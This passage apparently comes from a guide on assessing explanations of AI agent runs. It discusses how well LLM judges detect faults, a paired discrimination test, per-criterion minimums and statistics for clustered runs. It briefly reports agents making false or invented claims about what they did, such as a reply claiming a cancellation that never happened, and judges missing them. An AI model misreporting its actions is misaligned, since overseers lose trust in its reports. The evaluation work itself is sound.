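The judge did much better on faithfulness, where it had the staged report as a reference. It rejected 14 of the 16 explanations that people considered unfaithful to the log. However, it also rejected about 20 of the 70 that people accepted, so only 14 of its about 34 rejections matched people's. Twelve of those 20 came from the single-prompt reports, so the judge may partly have penalised explanations for differing from the staged report, even when they matched the log. The improvement may not be due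 to the staged report alone, because the question also changed from overall quality to faithfulness. Asking the same question with and without the report would show how much the report helped.

The judge could still save people some work. When it accepted an explanation as faithful, people agreed in about 50 of 52 cases. If that held elsewhere, people could concentrate on the explanations it rejected and check only a sample of the rest.

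A larger sample doesn't help a model judge notice differences it tends to miss. Vineis and colleagues also had the model compare staged and direct explanations for more than 400 runs. It gave both the same exhaustiveness rating in 395 of 417 cases, with an average difference of 0.07 of a category, while people put the difference at 0.85 on 26 runs. The narrow 95% interval for the judge's average difference, 0.02 to 0.12, doesn't measure whether its ratings are accurate.

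Limonad and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the people in their survey. They told each model to answer as a person with the respondent's education, digital skills and other characteristics. The correlation with people's fidelity ratings was 0.25 for GPT-4o and 0.22 for Llama, and GPT-4o's correlation for interpretability was 0.13. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation, though they call the results promising. The correlations are low partly because people differ from one another and the prompts didn't include how much each person trusted language models. It would be fairer to compare the models' ratings with the average human rating for each explanation, but there were only 12 explanations.

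### What judges miss when they see only the outcome

A judge can also seem to detect faults that it has no way of seeing. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how this happens, using an artificial customer-service desk. A script handles refund requests correctly, and the experimenter creates each faulty run by making one change to a correct run, such as skipping the eligibility check before a refund. This gave 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults. Four of the faults leave the final reply to the customer unchanged.

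A small model, Qwen2.5 14B, read only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each of these four faults, which looks like partial success. But it flagged the corresponding correct runs just as often, because it was reading identical text. It distrusted certain replies, such as those granting full refunds, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting

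paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

This was zero for all four faults. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these runs and none of the 100 correct ones, a paired discrimination of 1.

The instructions mattered as well as the information. When the model could see every step but had to judge only the reply, the figure was 0.69. A smaller model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its 99% detection rate was uninformative. A majority vote over three attempts tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because the attempts mostly missed the same faults.

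Even the step-by-step judge often missed invented claims in the agent's reply, a weakness that matters for explanations. One fault, which had four versions, added an invented promise to the reply. The judge caught one version all 8 times, but the other three only once in 42 runs. In one case, the reply said that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the run. The judge went through the steps, found the procedure correct and passed the run. A judge could make the same mistake with Account 1 by confirming that the flight agent searched, checked C and booked it, without checking the claim about B's terms.

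These numbers come from one simple environment and two small models, so stronger judges may do better, but no judge can detect a fault that changes nothing it reads. Real failures also looked different. When a model ran the desk itself, automatic checks found that it went wrong in 13 of 60 runs, always by stopping too early, and the step-by-step judge flagged only six of them.

An assessor can adapt the paired test to explanations by taking some that people have checked, inserting one false claim into a copy of each, and giving the judge both versions with the log. A judge that flags 80% of the altered copies and 70% of the originals has a paired discrimination of only 0.10.

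### Four results and a minimum for each

Once the results are in, it is tempting to average them. Suppose that 40 travellers per account answer the comprehension questions, and that 38, 38 and 36 of them get the answers right for Accounts 1, 2 and 3. (These numbers are invented, like the other results for the flight run.) Together with the earlier results, that gives:

| | Account 1 | Account 2 | Account 3 |
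|---|---|---|---|
| Claims supported | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Replays predicted correctly | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Readers who understood it | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Right decisions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

Account 1 has a higher average score than Account 2, although it is the only account that contains a false claim. Its good results on prediction and clarity made up for the false claim. They shouldn't, because a clear falsehood can do more harm than a confusing one. The four scores also measure different things, so averaging them makes little sense.

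It is better to set a minimum for each of the four results before seeing any of them, and to report them separately. The minimum should depend on what the explanation is for. The levels below are examples, and an assessor would adjust them according to how serious a mistake would be.

| Purpose | Soundness | Accuracy | Interpretability | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to keep the ticket | no false or unsupported claim that affects the choice | report it, but set no minimum | 75% of travellers understand it | more right decisions than with the booking confirmation alone |
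| Let the agent book unsupervised | the same, over a sample of bookings | 80% of replays predicted, with rival explanations ruled out | 75% of travellers understand it | people restrict the agent more often when they should, and not when they shouldn't |
| Fix the page error | a log entry for every claim | replays confirm the cause | developers understand it | more correct fixes than with the log alone |
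| Investigate a complaint | a log entry for every claim, and a list of gaps in the log | tested, or labelled as untested | investigators and both parties understand it | more correct findings than with the log alone |

Accuracy has no minimum for the first purpose because the traveller can check the fares directly.

For percentages, the lower end of the 95% interval should be above the minimum. If the minimum is 80%, nine correct predictions out of ten are not enough, but 90 out of 100 are.

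### What to count

Missing explanations should count as failures. In the study by Vineis and colleagues, direct prompting produced no explanation for 99 of 548 runs (18.1%), and the quality ratings exclude these runs. People rated 26 direct explanations, including three without a matching judge rating, and found 8 (31%) good overall. Six other runs in this set had no explanation, and counting them as failures lowers the share to 8 of 32 (25%).

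The missing cases are also unlikely to be typical. Some logs were too long for the free version of the model the researchers used, and people most need explanations for long runs. A paid version might have avoided some of these failures, so the 18.1% partly reflects the set-up.

Runs of the same task shouldn't count as separate evidence. The 32 rated runs came from only 12 questions, which up to three agents had each answered. If a question is easy to explain, it will probably be easy for all three. Vineis and colleagues handle this with a permutation test that treats each question as one cluster:

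1. For each run, subtract the rating of one method's explanation from the rating of the other's.
2. Group these differences by question.
3. Reverse the sign of every difference in some of the groups, and recalculate the average. Do this for every possible combination of groups.
4. Find the share of combinations whose average is at least as large as the real one. This is the p-value.

If the methods were equally good, reversing the signs would make no systematic difference. With 12 questions, there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of signs, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/4,096, or about 0.0002. With five questions, there are only 32 combinations, so the p-value can't be lower than about 0.03, however many agents answer each question. In the study, people rated the staged explanations 1.35 categories higher overall than the direct ones, with an adjusted p-value of 0.0019.

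Another way to see the problem is to estimate how many independent runs the data are worth. If n runs come in groups of about m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, then

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The 32 runs fall into groups of about 2.7. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 within groups, they provide about as much information as 17 independent runs. Replays of the flight run are limited in the same way, because a hundred of them still cover only one booking.

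Finally, small error rates add up over a long run. If an explainer describes each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it describes all 30 steps of a run correctly is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

If errors were independent, an explainer would need to be right about 99.8% of the time at each step to get all 30 steps right 95% of the time. Errors are seldom independent, though. An explainer that misreads a date at step 3 may repeat the mistake at every later step, so for the same error rate per step, more runs would be free of errors. An assessor should therefore count the fully correct accounts directly instead of estimating them from the rate per step. A single wrong step may also be harmless, so it helps to report separately how many accounts contain an error that could change the reader's decision.

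If 90% of an explainer's accounts meet the minimum for each of the four criteria taken separately, the share that meet all four could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Finding the actual share requires testing the same accounts on every criterion.

### The verdict on the three accounts

| | Account 1 | Account 2 | Account 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 2 of 4 claims supported, 1 contradicted | 3 of 3 claims supported | 4 of 4 claims supported |
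| Accuracy | predicts 9 of 10 replays | predicts 1 of 10 replays | predicts 9 of 10 replays |
| Interpretability | 38 of 40 readers understood it | 38 of 40 readers understood it | 36 of 40 readers understood it |
| Usefulness (gain in right decisions) | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| For deciding whether to keep the ticket | reject: false about B's terms | inadequate: true, but no help in choosing | accept |
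| For letting the agent book unsupervised | reject: false about B's terms | reject: its reasons don't predict what the agent does | not yet: too few replays, and a rival explanation remains |

All three accounts clear the minimum for interpretability, including Account 3, whose interval is about 0.77 to 0.96. Account 3's gain in right decisions has an interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.54, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

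The assessor would need about 100 replays instead of ten before anyone relied on Account 3 to let the agent book unsupervised. Some of those replays would need to test the rival explanation that the agent books the last fare it opened. The assessor would also need to repeat the test on other bookings.
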